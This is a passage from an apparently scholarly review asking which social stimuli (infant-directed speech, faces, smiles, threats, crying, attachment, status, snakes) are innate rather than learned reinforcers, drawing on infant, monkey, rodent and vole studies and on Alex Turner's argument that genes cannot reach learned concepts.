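Adults often speak to babies slowly, in a high voice that rises and falls a lot. Psychologists call this infant-directed speech, and it may be what Rolls has in mind when he lists soothing vocalisations as rewards. Many small studies had found that babies prefer it to ordinary adult conversation. The ManyBabies Consortium (2020) tested this with 2,329 babies aged 3 to 15 months in 67 laboratories. The researchers measured how long each baby kept looking at a picture while a recording played.

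Babies looked longer when they heard infant-directed speech, by 0.35 standard deviations. This is about half the average of 0.67 found in earlier studies. A difference of 0.35 would mean that roughly six in ten babies looked longer for infant-directed speech.

Looking time is a weaker measure of reward than the babies' choice of pauses in DeCasper's study. In many of the laboratories, looking away ended the sound, so a baby could have kept looking in order to keep listening. But a lively voice might also just hold a baby's attention or wake it up, so that it looks longer at the picture in front of it without finding the voice rewarding. To rule this out, an experimenter could play infant-directed speech to half the babies only when they looked away, and see whether they learned to do so.

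The preference was stronger in older babies and in those learning North American English, the dialect in the recordings. Experience therefore seems to increase the preference, though part of the age difference could be maturation. Some evidence suggests that the preference does not start with hearing the mother in the womb. Nobuo Masataka (1999) tested two-day-old hearing babies whose deaf parents communicated in sign language, and they looked longer when they heard singing meant for babies than singing meant for adults. They must have heard other people's voices before birth, but probably very little singing to babies. If looking longer does reflect reward, the melody of infant-directed speech is a stronger candidate for an innate reward than the mother's own voice.

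## Faces and facial expressions

A foetus hears voices but never sees a face, so a newborn's response to faces should be easier to interpret than its response to voices. Rolls's table lists smiles as rewards and threatening faces as punishers, and he gives the sight of an angry face as an example of a punisher. Rolls (2017) was less sure in *Evolution of the Emotional Brain*, where he included among the primary reinforcers "perhaps certain visual stimuli such as face expression".

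Three claims about babies and faces are easy to confuse. The first is that babies look at faces more than at other things, the second is that they can tell a smile from a scowl, and the third is that a smile rewards them and a scowl punishes them before they have learned what either leads to. Expressions would count as innate reinforcers only if the third claim were true, and most of the research is about the first two.

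### What newborns look at

In 1975 Carolyn Goren and colleagues tested 40 babies about nine minutes after birth by slowly moving a head-shaped board across each baby's view. The babies turned their eyes and heads further to follow the board when it had a face drawn on it than when the same features were scrambled or the board was blank. Mark Johnson and colleagues (1991) repeated the experiment in two hospitals with babies in their first hour and got the same basic result. They also found that babies' preference for following faces declines during the second month.

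Babies nine minutes old prefer face-like patterns, though they have had almost no chance to learn that faces bring milk. But the preference may be for something simpler than a face. Francesca Simion and colleagues found that newborns also prefer patterns with more elements in the upper half, even when these look nothing like a face.

In *The Human Fetus Preferentially Engages with Face-like Visual Stimuli*, Reid, Dunn and colleagues (2017) looked for a preference for face-like patterns before birth. They shone three dots of light through the mother's abdomen at 39 foetuses in the last third of pregnancy. The dots formed either a rough face, with two dots above one, or the same pattern upside down. Each pattern moved past the foetus five times. On average, foetuses turned their heads towards the upright pattern 1.14 times and towards the inverted one 0.52 times.

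This result is shaky. In *Methodological problems in a study of fetal visual perception* (2018), Scheel, Ritchie and colleagues identified three problems that they thought put the conclusion in doubt. Reid and colleagues had already corrected their published averages, but the corrected figures are still slightly inconsistent. Turns towards the upright pattern minus turns away from it should come to 0.81, but the paper gives 0.77. A scientist quoted by Gizmodo found a preference before birth plausible but said the study did not show one. In *Response to Scheel et al* (2018), Reid's team stood by its conclusions and said the best test would be for another laboratory to repeat the experiment.

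The outcome matters little, because the newborn studies already make learning an unlikely explanation. Their main limitation is that they measure only a response, following a face. The superior colliculus, a midbrain region that helps steer the eyes and head, could turn a baby towards faces without the sight of a face being a goal.

Gail Walton and colleagues (1992) came closer to testing reward. They let babies 12 to 36 hours old control a picture by sucking, and the babies sucked more to see their mother's face than a stranger's. Babies can't be born knowing what their mothers look like, so a particular face can gain value within a day or so. The mother has also fed and held the baby during that time.

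### Monkeys that had never seen a face

Two deprivation experiments on monkeys seem to contradict each other. Yoichi Sugita (2008) reared Japanese macaques for 6 to 24 months without letting them see a face. When he showed them photographs, they seemed to prefer human and monkey faces to objects, and to tell similar faces apart. McKone, Crookes and Kanwisher (2008) counted this among the findings that had overturned the view that people learn to recognise faces slowly, through experience.

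Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, reared three rhesus macaques without letting them see faces, by having their keepers wear welders' masks. The monkeys had toys, moving fur-covered dummies and several play sessions a day. By about 200 days of age, normally reared monkeys have four or five patches of cortex that respond more to faces than to objects. The deprived monkeys had weak and inconsistent face patches or none, although their patches for hands, bodies and scenes were normal. When shown pictures containing both faces and hands, all four normally reared monkeys looked more at the faces, and all three deprived monkeys looked more at the hands.

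Arcaro and colleagues concluded that looking at faces is not innate. They also pointed out that Sugita's face-deprived monkeys looked more at faces only on average, and that the difference was not statistically significant.

Much of the conflict disappears because the experiments made different comparisons. Sugita compared faces with objects, while Arcaro and colleagues compared them with hands. Gloved hands are probably the most important thing in the world to a monkey that masked people have fed and played with, so it could prefer hands to faces and still be somewhat attracted to faces. Also, a nonsignificant difference in a small group doesn't prove that there is no preference.

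Arcaro and colleagues also did not show their monkeys any pictures of faces for the first 90 days, to avoid exposing them to faces early on. If monkeys' early preference fades as human babies' does, it could have disappeared by then. *Face processing in animal models* cites work on three-week-old rhesus macaques, also reared without faces, as support for a rough early representation of faces that experience then refines. In *Experience-dependent changes in the development of face preferences in infant rhesus monkeys* (2016), infants preferred from birth to look at faces of their own species rather than another's, though the preference later reversed.

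Arcaro and Livingstone (2024), in *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, accept that newborn primates prefer to look at face-like images but maintain that the brain's face areas need experience to develop. The two experiments are compatible if monkeys are born with a weak attraction to roughly face-like patterns, which fades if they never see faces. Arcaro and colleagues object that such a predisposition would be hard to distinguish from learning. That seems true of an older monkey's interest in faces, but not of babies' behavior minutes after birth.

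The deprived monkeys' interest in hands is the most relevant result for reward. They came to look at hands because those were the part of their keepers they saw bringing food and play. If normal monkeys look at faces for the same reason, much of the attraction of a face is learned.

### Telling expressions apart

Teresa Farroni and colleagues (2007) ran three experiments on newborns' responses to facial expressions. In two, they found no evidence that babies could tell a fearful face from a neutral one. In the third, babies looked longer at a happy face than at a fearful one. The babies were a few days old, and Farroni and colleagues suggested that they might have acquired the preference since birth. The babies in Walton's study had learned about their mothers' faces in less time.

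Older babies can make more distinctions. *Picture recognition in animals and humans*, a review (Bovet and Vauclair, 2000), describes a study in which 7-month-olds' brain responses differed between happy and fearful faces, but not between angry and fearful ones. *Subcortical Facilitation of Behavioral Responses to Threat* reports that infants as young as eight months detect angry faces faster than happy ones. It suggests that early sensitivity to threats may not be entirely learned, because infants have met few of them. This argument is stronger for snakes than for angry faces, since most eight-month-olds have seen an angry person. An angry face may also stand out because it is unusual.

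Experience affects how well monkeys read expressions. O'Callaghan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Maternal care predicts facial expression processing in macaques*, tested 83 rhesus macaques and gave each a combined score for its responses to different expressions. Monkeys whose mothers had groomed and cradled them more in infancy scored higher, and scores rose with age until about four years. O'Callaghan and colleagues conclude that the perception of expressions is not innate in macaques, which goes further than their evidence. The effects of grooming and cradling only just reached statistical significance, and attentive mothers may also pass on genes that raise the scores. An innate ability could also improve with practice.

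A complete lack of early experience with faces may permanently impair the brain's response to facial expressions. In *The role of early visual experience on facial expression and identity tuning*, Sharma and Livingstone (2025) recorded from neurons in three face-deprived monkeys two, three or five years after the monkeys had started seeing faces. They could tell from the recordings whether a normal monkey was looking at a threatening or a neutral face, but could not do so for the deprived monkeys.

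Most of these studies measure how much the subject looks at a face, which is an especially poor guide to the value of a threat. O'Callaghan's monkeys looked less at a screaming face than at a neutral one, and they looked more at a threatening face the more intense the threat was. If looking measured reward, these results would imply that screams are punishing and threats are rewarding. But the monkeys presumably watched the threatening faces because it is dangerous to look away from an animal that may attack.

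### Does a face mean the same thing everywhere?

The best-known evidence that expressions are innate comes from Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen, who visited the Fore, a people in the highlands of Papua New Guinea, in the late 1960s. They tested the Fore with the least contact with outsiders. They told each person a short story, for example about someone whose child had died, and asked which of a few photographs of Western faces matched it. For most emotions, most people chose the photograph that Ekman and Friesen expected, but they did not reliably distinguish fear from surprise.

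Carlos Crivelli and colleagues (2016) found a more striking disagreement in the Trobriand Islands, also in Papua New Guinea. They showed adolescents the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners call fearful, and many of them matched it with anger and threat. When the researchers asked which face was threatening, Trobrianders chose the gasping face, while Spaniards chose the scowl.

In a review, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues (2019) argue that such disagreements are not isolated exceptions. They accept that people scowl when angry, and smile when happy, more often than chance. But people are often angry without scowling, and scowl for other reasons, such as concentrating. Barrett and colleagues also argue that asking people to choose from a short list exaggerates their agreement, because the list guides them towards the expected answer.

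In defence of universality, Alan Cowen and colleagues (2019) argued that still photographs of six emotions capture only a small part of what faces convey, so poor agreement about them is not a fair test. In 2021 Cowen and another group used software to find 16 kinds of facial expression in 6 million videos from 144 countries. Each expression tended to occur in particular situations, and about 70% of these associations held across 12 regions of the world. Cross-cultural studies also generally find that people recognise other groups' expressions better than chance, though less well than their own group's.

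The two sides disagree less about the data than about how much agreement should count as "universal". Clearly, expressions are not arbitrary in the way words are, nor does each have one fixed meaning.

All this work tests what people think a facial expression means or when they make it, not whether seeing it is innately rewarding. Blind children make expressions similar to those of sighted children, which suggests that people don't have to see a smile to produce one. But a baby could be born to smile and still have to learn that other people's smiles are good. Agreement across societies about what smiles mean doesn't rule out such learning, because people who smile at a child tend to treat it kindly in every society.

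Disagreement between cultures matters more. If Trobrianders find the gasping face threatening and Spaniards do not, its value cannot come entirely from an inheritance all humans share. However, nobody seems to have tested whether Trobrianders would work to avoid seeing it.

### Sackett's isolated monkeys

Gene Sackett (1966) came much closer to testing the value of a threat. He reared rhesus monkeys alone for their first nine months and regularly projected colour slides into their cages. Some slides showed monkeys threatening, playing, exploring or holding infants, and others showed things such as landscapes and patterns. At times the monkeys could switch on the slides themselves by touching a lever.

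When the monkeys were between about 80 and 120 days old, the threat slides often disturbed them, making them rock, huddle and back away, and they very rarely touched the lever to turn these slides on. They had been seeing pictures of threats for weeks, and no monkey had ever attacked them after a threat, so they are unlikely to have learned that a threatening face leads to harm. Sackett concluded that the fear was inborn and appeared as the monkeys matured.

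Touching a lever has no natural connection with threats, so the experiment bears on the third of the four questions as well as the fourth. But a frightened monkey huddled in a corner rarely touches any lever, so the low rate could be a side effect of fear rather than a sign that the monkeys were avoiding the slides. Sackett could have separated these explanations with a lever that turned the threat off. The monkeys would have learned to use it if they disliked the picture, but not if they were too frightened to move.

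It is also unclear which part of the pictures the monkeys were responding to. A picture of a threatening monkey shows its posture as well as its face, and the staring eyes alone might have been enough to cause the response. If the monkeys were responding to the posture or the eyes rather than the whole face, the entry on the list would change, but it would still be an unlearned punisher.

We also don't know what the monkeys took the pictures to be. Bovet and Vauclair describe other monkeys that at first retreated from slides of faces or threatened them, but stopped once they discovered that the pictures never responded. Similar learning may explain why Sackett's effect appeared mainly during one period. In the 1966 experiment, pictures of infants and threats drew the most exploration and play. But according to Bovet and Vauclair's summary of Sackett's work with slides, isolated monkeys explored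 nonsocial pictures more than social ones. So it isn't clear that isolated monkeys generally find pictures of other monkeys attractive.

Sackett's result can be reconciled with the finding that face-deprived monkeys lack normal neuronal responses to threatening faces. Sackett's monkeys saw faces on the slides from early in life, but they had no experience of what a threat leads to. A monkey may need to see faces to develop the ability to tell a threat from a neutral expression, but not need to learn that threats are bad. On the definition used here, the badness of the threat would then be innate.

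Sackett's evidence comes from a single small experiment, and O'Callaghan and colleagues cite later studies in which isolated macaques responded to expressions differently from socially reared ones. Abnormal responses after isolation are not surprising, since Melzack found that dogs raised in isolation responded abnormally to pain. It is harder to explain why isolation would create a fear of threats in particular.

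### Rewarding babies with a smile

Harriet Rheingold, Jacob Gewirtz and Helen Ross (1959) tested whether social attention reinforces the sounds that babies make. They studied 21 three-month-olds who lived in an institution. For two days, an experimenter leaned over the cot with a blank face and counted each baby's sounds. For the next two days, she answered each sound with a smile, clucking noises and a light touch on the belly. The babies came to make nearly twice as many sounds, then made fewer when she stopped responding.

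The smile always came with a noise and a touch, so any of the three could have been the reward. There is good evidence that stroking alone is reinforcing.

A friendly adult might make a baby more talkative without rewarding the baby's sounds. To check this, an experimenter can give other babies the same attention regardless of when they make sounds. Paul Weisberg (1963) did this and found that babies made more sounds only when the attention depended on their sounds. Kathleen Bloom and Anne Esposito (1975), however, found that attention increased the sounds about as much when it didn't depend on them.

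Claire Poulson (1983) used a stricter test. A few babies about three months old sometimes got their parents' attention for making sounds and sometimes for *not* making them. The babies made more sounds under the first rule. If attention merely excited them, it should have done so under both rules, so the difference is reasonable evidence that attention was acting as a reward.

Studies of slightly older babies support this. In *Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning*, infants whose mothers responded to their babbling began to use sound patterns from the mothers' speech, while infants who got responses unrelated to their babbling did not. Newswise's *Babies learn power of voice through experimentation* reports that babies learned between three and five months that their sounds affect adults, and that their expectations of strangers were linked to how responsive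 their caregivers had been.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the smile. Danielle Shore and Erin Heerey (2011) provide better evidence from adults, who would give up a little money in a game for the chance to see a genuine smile. Smiles are therefore reinforcers for adults, but they may be learned reinforcers, as money is, because adults have had decades to learn what smiles lead to.

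### Could smiles get their value from food, warmth and touch?

By three months, a baby has seen many smiles, usually from someone about to feed, warm or stroke it. This pairing is close to ideal for creating a secondary reinforcer, and several findings fit the idea that smiles become rewarding this way.

Newborns work to see the face of the person who has been feeding them, and monkeys raised without seeing faces look at hands more than faces. O'Callaghan and colleagues cite work in which babies whose mothers were more sensitive to their needs had stronger brain responses to happy faces. A sensitive mother's smile more reliably predicts something good, so it should gain more value, although shared genes could produce the same correlation.

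Two results suggest that faces don't get their value only from the rewards paired with them. If they did, sugar alone should have made babies prefer the researcher's face in the experiment that combined sugar with eye contact, but it did not. Dettmer, Kaburu and colleagues (2016) studied related effects in monkeys in *Neonatal face-to-face interactions promote later social behaviour in infant rhesus monkeys*. In the work that O'Callaghan and colleagues summarise, nursery-reared monkeys became more interested in social things if people interacted with them face to face, but not if people only handled them, so touch alone can't explain the effect. Neither experiment compared a smile with any other expression, so the effects could come from eye contact or a partner who responds, rather than from smiling.

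Monkeys could provide a direct test, because an experimenter can control which expressions they see and what follows. Macaques smack their lips as a friendly gesture, much as humans smile. Infants could grow up with masked keepers and see other monkeys' expressions only on a screen:

- For half the infants, a lip-smacking face would always come just before milk and warmth, and a threatening face would come before nothing.
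- For the other half, the threatening face would come before milk and warmth, and the lip-smacking face before nothing.
- All the infants would see both faces equally often, so that none lacked the experience needed to tell them apart.

The experimenter would then give each infant two levers, one for each face, without milk. If value comes only from pairing, each infant should work for whichever face used to be followed by milk. If lip-smacking is an innate reward, infants in the second group should also work for it, although nothing good has ever followed it. If threats are innate punishers, the same infants should begin to avoid the threatening face at around 80 days, even though milk has always followed it. A third lever that turned off the threatening face would guard against the problem with Sackett's experiment.

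A possibility between the two accounts is that babies inherit a readiness to learn the value of smiles faster than that of other expressions. Researchers could test this harmlessly by having an adult smile before gently stroking babies in one group, and puff out their cheeks before gently stroking babies in another. If both expressions became equally rewarding after the same number of strokes, babies would have no special readiness to learn the value of smiles. The babies would have to be very young, because older ones would already have learned to associate smiles with rewards.

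### Smiles, threats and the four questions

Newborns detect and follow face-like patterns. They can probably tell at least some expressions apart within days, though angry faces may take much longer. Three-month-olds will work for attention that includes a smile, and adults will pay a little for the smile itself. But no experiment so far has shown that a smile rewards an infant who has not already seen smiles accompany other good things, so Rolls's "perhaps" is still justified.

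The threatening face is a stronger candidate than the smile, at least in macaques. Sackett's monkeys had no experience from which to learn that a threatening face was bad, whereas human babies see plenty of smiles and could learn to value them. There is no comparable evidence about threatening faces in human babies. If people do inherit a dislike of threatening faces, the Trobriand results suggest that experience can still influence which face they see as a threat.

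## Attachment, approval and status

A baby can see a smile or a scowl, but many of the other social entries in Rolls's table are harder to perceive directly. Attachment is a bond with a particular individual, and status depends on what many people think. Genes could presumably specify a response to a sound, such as an infant's crying, more easily than a response to other people's opinions.

### Crying babies

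*Evidence for a Caregiving Instinct* describes a baby's cry as high and very variable in pitch, often with a tremor and sudden changes in its harmonics. A fairly simple circuit could pick out such a sound without the listener knowing what a baby is.

Rolls lists crying as a punisher for parents. An experimenter can test this by letting adults do something to stop the sound. *Effects of a learned helplessness task and infant temperment on mothers' responsivity* (1990), a thesis on 76 mothers, used a design that psychologists had developed by giving animals electric shocks. Some mothers could escape the sound of crying and others could not, and afterwards they tried a solvable task. The design makes sense only if mothers will learn an action to end the crying. It has an advantage over watching parents at home, who may pick up a crying baby to help the baby rather than to stop the noise.

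Parents seem to find crying less unpleasant than other adults do, though the evidence is mixed. If people learned to dislike crying, probably from the broken nights and worry that go with it, parents should dislike it more, because they have had far more of both. *Music training and empathy positively impact adults' sensitivity to infant distress* reports that some studies find parents rate crying as less unpleasant than non-parents do and that their hearts react less to it, while others find no difference. In *The GIVE Database*, parents rated babies' neutral and negative sounds more positively than non-parents did. Parents may get used to crying, or people who can't stand it may be less likely to have children.

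So adults probably don't learn to dislike crying by looking after babies, and Rolls's entry should not be limited to parents. It is harder to rule out that they learned to dislike it as babies, when they heard themselves cry whenever they were hungry or in pain. Crying is still a good candidate for a primary punisher, because a simple detector could recognise it and experience with babies doesn't seem to make it more unpleasant.

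### Cute babies and rat pups

Lorenz suggested in 1943 that people are naturally attracted to large foreheads, large low-set eyes, short noses and small chins, and that this makes them want to look after babies. In *The Motivational Salience of Infant Faces Is Similar for Men and Women*, Parsons, Young and colleagues (2011) measured how hard people would work to see such features. They showed 35 babies' faces and 35 adults' faces to 71 people aged 17 to 24 who had little or no experience of caring for babies. Each face stayed on the screen for five seconds unless the viewer kept pressing one key to keep it there longer or another to remove it sooner. The viewers knew the task would take the same time whatever they did, so they had no reason to hurry.

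Men and women both kept the most babyish faces on screen longest. Women rated the babies as more attractive than men did, but they didn't work harder to see them. *Aesthetic and Incentive Salience of Cute Infant Faces* also found that people worked to keep cuter babies in view longer, and that cuteness had a much bigger effect than whether the baby looked happy.

Pressing a key has no natural connection with babies, so cuteness passes the test of reinforcing an arbitrary action. But Parsons's viewers did not look at babies for longer than at adults of average attractiveness, so they seem to have valued certain features rather than babies in general. In *Gender Differences in the Motivational Processing of Babies*, a small study, men and women worked equally hard to see normal babies, but women worked harder than men to shorten their view of babies with facial abnormalities. If babies in general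 were rewarding, viewers should not work to see less of some of them.

By age 20, people have seen many babies, dolls and cartoon animals, usually in pleasant circumstances, so these studies can't answer the fourth question. Lorenz's features are simple enough for an inherited detector to recognize, so their value could be unlearned, but their simplicity is not evidence that it is.

*Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* reports that female rats press a lever to get access to pups, and sometimes press more for pups than for cocaine. How rewarding pups are depends on the female's reproductive state. Female rats that have never given birth tend to avoid pups, and Hauser and Gandelman found that nursing mice pressed a lever for a pup at a much higher rate than virgins did.

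This looks like the salt appetite, with the hormones of pregnancy and nursing in place of a lack of sodium. But a mother has also lived with pups, and experience alone can have some effect. In *Wired for motherhood*, virgin mice that had spent time with pups also retrieved them, although on the first day of testing they hesitated between sniffing a pup and picking it up, which mothers rarely did. A better test would be to give the hormones of a new mother to virgins that had never met a pup, and see whether they press a lever for their first pup.

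### Pups that don't call for their mothers

Infants also need to want their parents. Harlow's experiments with monkeys had shown that milk does not explain this attachment, and some researchers suspected that the brain's own opioids were responsible. Anna Moles and colleagues (2004) studied mouse pups without the gene for the mu-opioid receptor, through which morphine acts. These pups made fewer ultrasonic calls than normal pups when separated from their mothers. They called normally in the cold or when they smelled a strange male, so they could still call and become distressed. They also showed no preference for their own mothers' cues. Scientific American reported the study as a sign that the opioid system plays a role in the bond between mother and infant.

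*Early Social Enrichment Improves Social Motivation and Skills* (Garbugino, Centofante and D'Amato, 2016), from the same laboratory, reports a similar pattern. When placed alone in a beaker at eight days old, normal pups called more on clean bedding than on bedding from their own cage, while the knockouts called about equally on both, as if the smell of home made no difference.

This gene affects more than attachment, because opioids are involved in many kinds of pleasure and pain. If normal pups learn to value their mother entirely through milk, warmth and licking, a pup that gets less pleasure from those things would have less reason to miss her. The result therefore fits both the view that attachment is a primary reward and the view that it is a secondary one.

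Unusual mothering may also have caused some of the difference in Garbugino's experiment, because the knockouts' parents lacked the receptor too. When a second nursing female shared the cage, knockouts grew up to spend more time near another mouse than near an object, as normal mice do. Knockouts with only one mother did not reliably do this. Extra care therefore made up for part of the deficit, even though the second female also lacked the receptor. But it did not change how much the knockouts called on clean bedding.

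### Voles that bond without the oxytocin receptor

Prairie voles are North American rodents that form lasting pairs. A vole that has lived with a mate for several days prefers huddling with that mate to exploring a stranger, and often attacks strangers of the opposite sex. For decades, the hormone oxytocin seemed essential to this bond. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* describes experiments in which females came to prefer a particular male after an infusion of oxytocin into the brain, unless they also got a drug that blocks the oxytocin receptor.

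Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, used gene editing to breed three lines of voles without a working oxytocin receptor. They housed each vole with a normal vole of the opposite sex for a week and then let it choose between this partner and a stranger. Males and females of all three lines spent more time huddling with their partners. They generally attacked strangers too, although this was not clear for males of one line. Vole mothers without the receptor raised some of their pups, whereas mouse mothers without it can't feed theirs. Fewer of these voles' pups survived than usual, and those that did were underweight at weaning.

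Several explanations could reconcile this with the drug studies. The drugs may also have acted on other receptors. Oxytocin can activate a receptor for vasopressin, a similar hormone, so that receptor may be able to support bonding too. Or voles that lack the oxytocin receptor from conception may develop another way of bonding, which an adult vole given a blocking drug has no time to do. Berendzen and colleagues found no rise in either hormone, though they could not exclude subtler compensation. They suggest removing the oxytocin receptor from particular brain regions in adults, and breeding voles that lack the vasopressin receptor or both receptors.

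The vole results show why drug experiments alone can't identify "the gene for" a reward. Activating a receptor with a drug can produce a behaviour, and blocking it in a normal adult can prevent the behaviour, even if the behaviour doesn't require the receptor's gene. Nor do the knockouts show that genes have little to do with pair bonding, because many genes together may build the circuit. Rolls writes that different genes specify each primary reinforcer. If he means that each reward has a gene it can't do without, the best-known candidate for pair bonding was the oxytocin receptor gene, and voles without it still form pair bonds. If he means that a different combination of genes builds each circuit, losing one gene need not abolish the reward, so a knockout that changes nothing is weak evidence against his claim.

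A gene's importance can also differ between similar species. *Impairments in the Initiation of Maternal Behavior in Oxytocin Receptor Knockout Mice* (Rich, deCárdenas and colleagues, 2014) reports that mice without the receptor have trouble starting to care for pups. The voles, by contrast, cared for theirs much as normal parents did. We should therefore be cautious about applying either result to humans.

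We can't tell from this evidence how much of a pair bond is learned. A vole can't be born preferring a particular partner, so it must learn which one to prefer. The unlearned part may be the value of mating and huddling, and a readiness to attach that value to whichever vole was there. Human love for a parent or a child could work the same way. Attachment could plausibly be an innate system for learning whom to value, but the individual someone loves is not a primary reinforcer.

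### Do babies prefer helpers?

Rolls's table also includes reciprocal altruism. If babies prefer cooperative individuals before they have much experience of cooperation, part of this reward may be unlearned. Kiley Hamlin and colleagues (2007) seemed to find such a preference. Babies watched a puppet try and fail to climb a hill. One character pushed it up, and another pushed it down. Given a choice between these two characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper.

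Critics suggested that the babies simply liked whichever character they had seen with a bouncing climber. Hamlin replied in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (2015) that the result depends on whether the climber looks towards its goal, which helps babies understand what it is trying to do. But other laboratories had trouble reproducing the basic result. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone used animated videos and had detailed advice from Hamlin, but only 16 of their 32 babies chose the helper.

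Kelsey Lucca and colleagues then organised a much larger test, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025). Thirty-seven laboratories tested 1,018 babies aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, and 567 provided usable data. Of the babies who saw the climber, 49% chose the helper. In a control condition, where the characters pushed a lifeless object, 56% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance. A preference close to the 93% that Hamlin originally found would have been very hard to miss.

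There may still be a weaker preference, or one that appears later or in other scenes. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* found that babies looked more at a helper in a scene with a ball, and suggests that looking may be a more sensitive measure than reaching. But looking is a worse measure of reward, since monkeys also look intently at threatening faces. Even a reliable preference would not have proved much about reciprocity, because ten-month-olds have received help since birth. The helper experiments so far provide little support for an innate liking for cooperative individuals.

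### Can genes attach reward to an idea?

Approval, reputation and status raise a more basic problem. A person has to learn what status is before recognising that someone else has more of it. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes therefore can't make such things rewarding directly. The argument can be set out like this:

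- **Premise:** To make an idea directly rewarding, genes would have to specify a circuit that detects when the brain is representing that idea.
- **Premise:** The brain learns ideas such as "she has higher status than me", and nothing fixes in advance which neurons will represent them.
- **Premise:** Genes can't specify a connection to neurons whose position and activity are not predictable.
- **Conclusion:** Genes can't attach reward directly to such ideas.

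Turner draws an analogy with someone who wants an artificial neural network to value trees. Before training, nobody can write code that will find the network's future concept of a tree. The argument does not apply to many of Rolls's entries, because the nerves from the eyes, ears and skin are in predictable places. Turner accepts that genes could wire up a detector for cute faces.

The second premise is the easiest to doubt. The concept of a person might be in roughly the same place in most people's brains, and genes could specify a connection to that place. Turner answers that people born blind have very differently organised brains and still care about others, but this shows only that caring does not require such a connection. A blind child might come to care through touch and voices instead, just as voles without the oxytocin receptor bond in another way.

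Turner estimated the chance that genes have access to several ideas of this kind at about 8%, and later lowered it to 3%, partly because of Lehrman's criticism of Lorenz. That seems a poor reason, because Lehrman's example of a chick's pecking growing out of movements it makes in the egg shows that pecking has a developmental history, but not that genes can't locate a learned concept.

*The heritability of human values* raises another objection, that people's values are partly heritable. But mathematical talent is heritable too, and nobody thinks genes specify algebra. Genes that affect how readily someone learns, or how strongly they feel simpler rewards, would also make values heritable.

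### Ways around the problem

Turner's argument is fairly convincing about direct connections. The more interesting replies concern indirect connections, in which genes shape what people come to value without specifying where the brain represents the idea.

A crude early detector may train a more accurate one. A newly hatched chick follows almost any large thing that moves nearby. This is usually its parent, so the chick learns to recognise its parent and follow nothing else. If a human is there instead, the chick may follow the human. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and the brain, has developed a general theory of this sort, in which innate circuits supply simple signals and the rest of the brain learns to predict them. Imagining a plan can then be rewarding if the person expects the plan to lead to something those circuits respond to.

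The same mechanism could explain altruism towards relatives. People can't perceive shared genes, but a child can notice who has always been around. If this is how people identify relatives, they should feel special concern for adopted siblings they grew up with, but not for biological siblings they never lived with.

Turner accepts imprinting, but points out that it starts from something the chick can see. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because both think that genes provide simple signals and the rest is learned. On that account, what the animal finally learns to value is a secondary reinforcer.

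The simple signals from which people learn to value approval could be a gaze, a friendly voice or a touch. For example, a child could learn to value approval if her parents look at her, praise her and hug her when she shares a toy. There is good evidence that touch has unlearned value, but none yet that a smile does.

Signals from inside the body are another route. According to one reply to Turner's essay, circuits for regulating the body existed long before the cortex, so genes could tie learned ideas to bodily states without having to find the ideas. Turner asked for evidence that this happens. Distress at isolation would be a useful example, because it could make company valuable to someone with no concept of a group. *Erratic Maternal Care Induces Avoidant-Like Attachment Deficits in a Mouse Model* describes neurons that make mouse pups call when they are alone. But warmth quiets these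 neurons, and in adult mice they are best known for driving hunger. So a pup's internal signal for being alone may partly be a signal for being cold or unfed.

### Approval, reciprocity and status

Distress at isolation and pleasure in friendly attention are plausible primary reinforcers, though no clean test supports either. What Rolls calls "group acceptance" could develop from both. Reputation is a weaker candidate because much of it consists of what people say when one isn't there. It offers no simple cue that an innate detector could respond to, so a person would have to learn the value of a reputation from the consequences of having a good or bad one.

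People care about their reputations after death, which can't bring them any further reward. This doesn't show that reputation is valuable in itself. A secondary reinforcer loses its value when someone repeatedly gets it and nothing follows, and nobody can have that experience with posthumous fame.

Reciprocity may not need to be listed as a separate innate reinforcer. Rolls holds that anger is a response to a missing reward. If so, someone who does a favour and expects one back will be angry when it doesn't come, without any innate detector for cheats. Turner doubts that anyone can name a simple cue that would reliably identify being cheated, and on this account the brain doesn't need one. The fact that people sometimes punish those who have cheated somebody else is harder to explain this way, but they could be generalising from their own experience of being cheated.

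People seek status in every society, but this doesn't show that its value is innate, because high status also brings food, safety and mates everywhere, so people could learn to value it. Rolls explains the appeal of power, status and wealth to men by saying that these make men attractive to women. If this is an account of why natural selection favoured the desire for status, it leaves open whether the value is learned. But if a particular man wants status because it attracts women, status is a secondary reinforcer for him. Wealth is the strangest item in the entry, because money is the standard example of something whose value people have to learn.

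## Snakes, physical attractiveness and landscapes

Nobody can see a reputation, but people can see snakes, faces and landscapes, so genes could plausibly build detectors for them. Researchers often call our responses to these things innate on evolutionary grounds. Snakes have killed primates for millions of years, so a primate that avoided them would have left more young. But natural selection could have produced that result in at least three ways:

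- Snakes are an innate punisher. An animal will work to escape or avoid the first snake it sees.
- Snakes innately draw attention. An animal notices them quickly or watches them closely, but does not necessarily mind them.
- Animals are prepared to learn to fear snakes. The first snake has no particular value, but an animal learns to fear it much more easily than it would learn to fear a flower.

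Writers often fail to distinguish innate fears from fears that people learn easily. For example, *A neuro‐behavioural model of neophobia* (2026) gives the fact that humans "readily learn to fear snakes" as an example of an innate fear. If people have to learn the fear, snakes are a secondary punisher, however quickly people learn it.

### Prepared learning

Early learning theorists assumed that an animal could associate any stimulus with any outcome equally well. *Conditional stimulus choices affect fear learning* calls this the equipotentiality principle and describes the evidence against it. In the best-known experiment, by John Garcia and Robert Koelling (1966), rats drank flavoured water while a light flashed and a clicker sounded. Rats that then became ill later avoided the flavour but not the light and noise, while rats that got electric shocks did the opposite. The rats could therefore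 learn about both kinds of cue, but which one they avoided depended on the outcome.

Martin Seligman proposed that natural selection had prepared animals to learn such associations quickly and lose them slowly. In 1971 he applied this to phobias. Many people are terrified of snakes and heights, but few of electrical outlets, which are more likely to hurt them.

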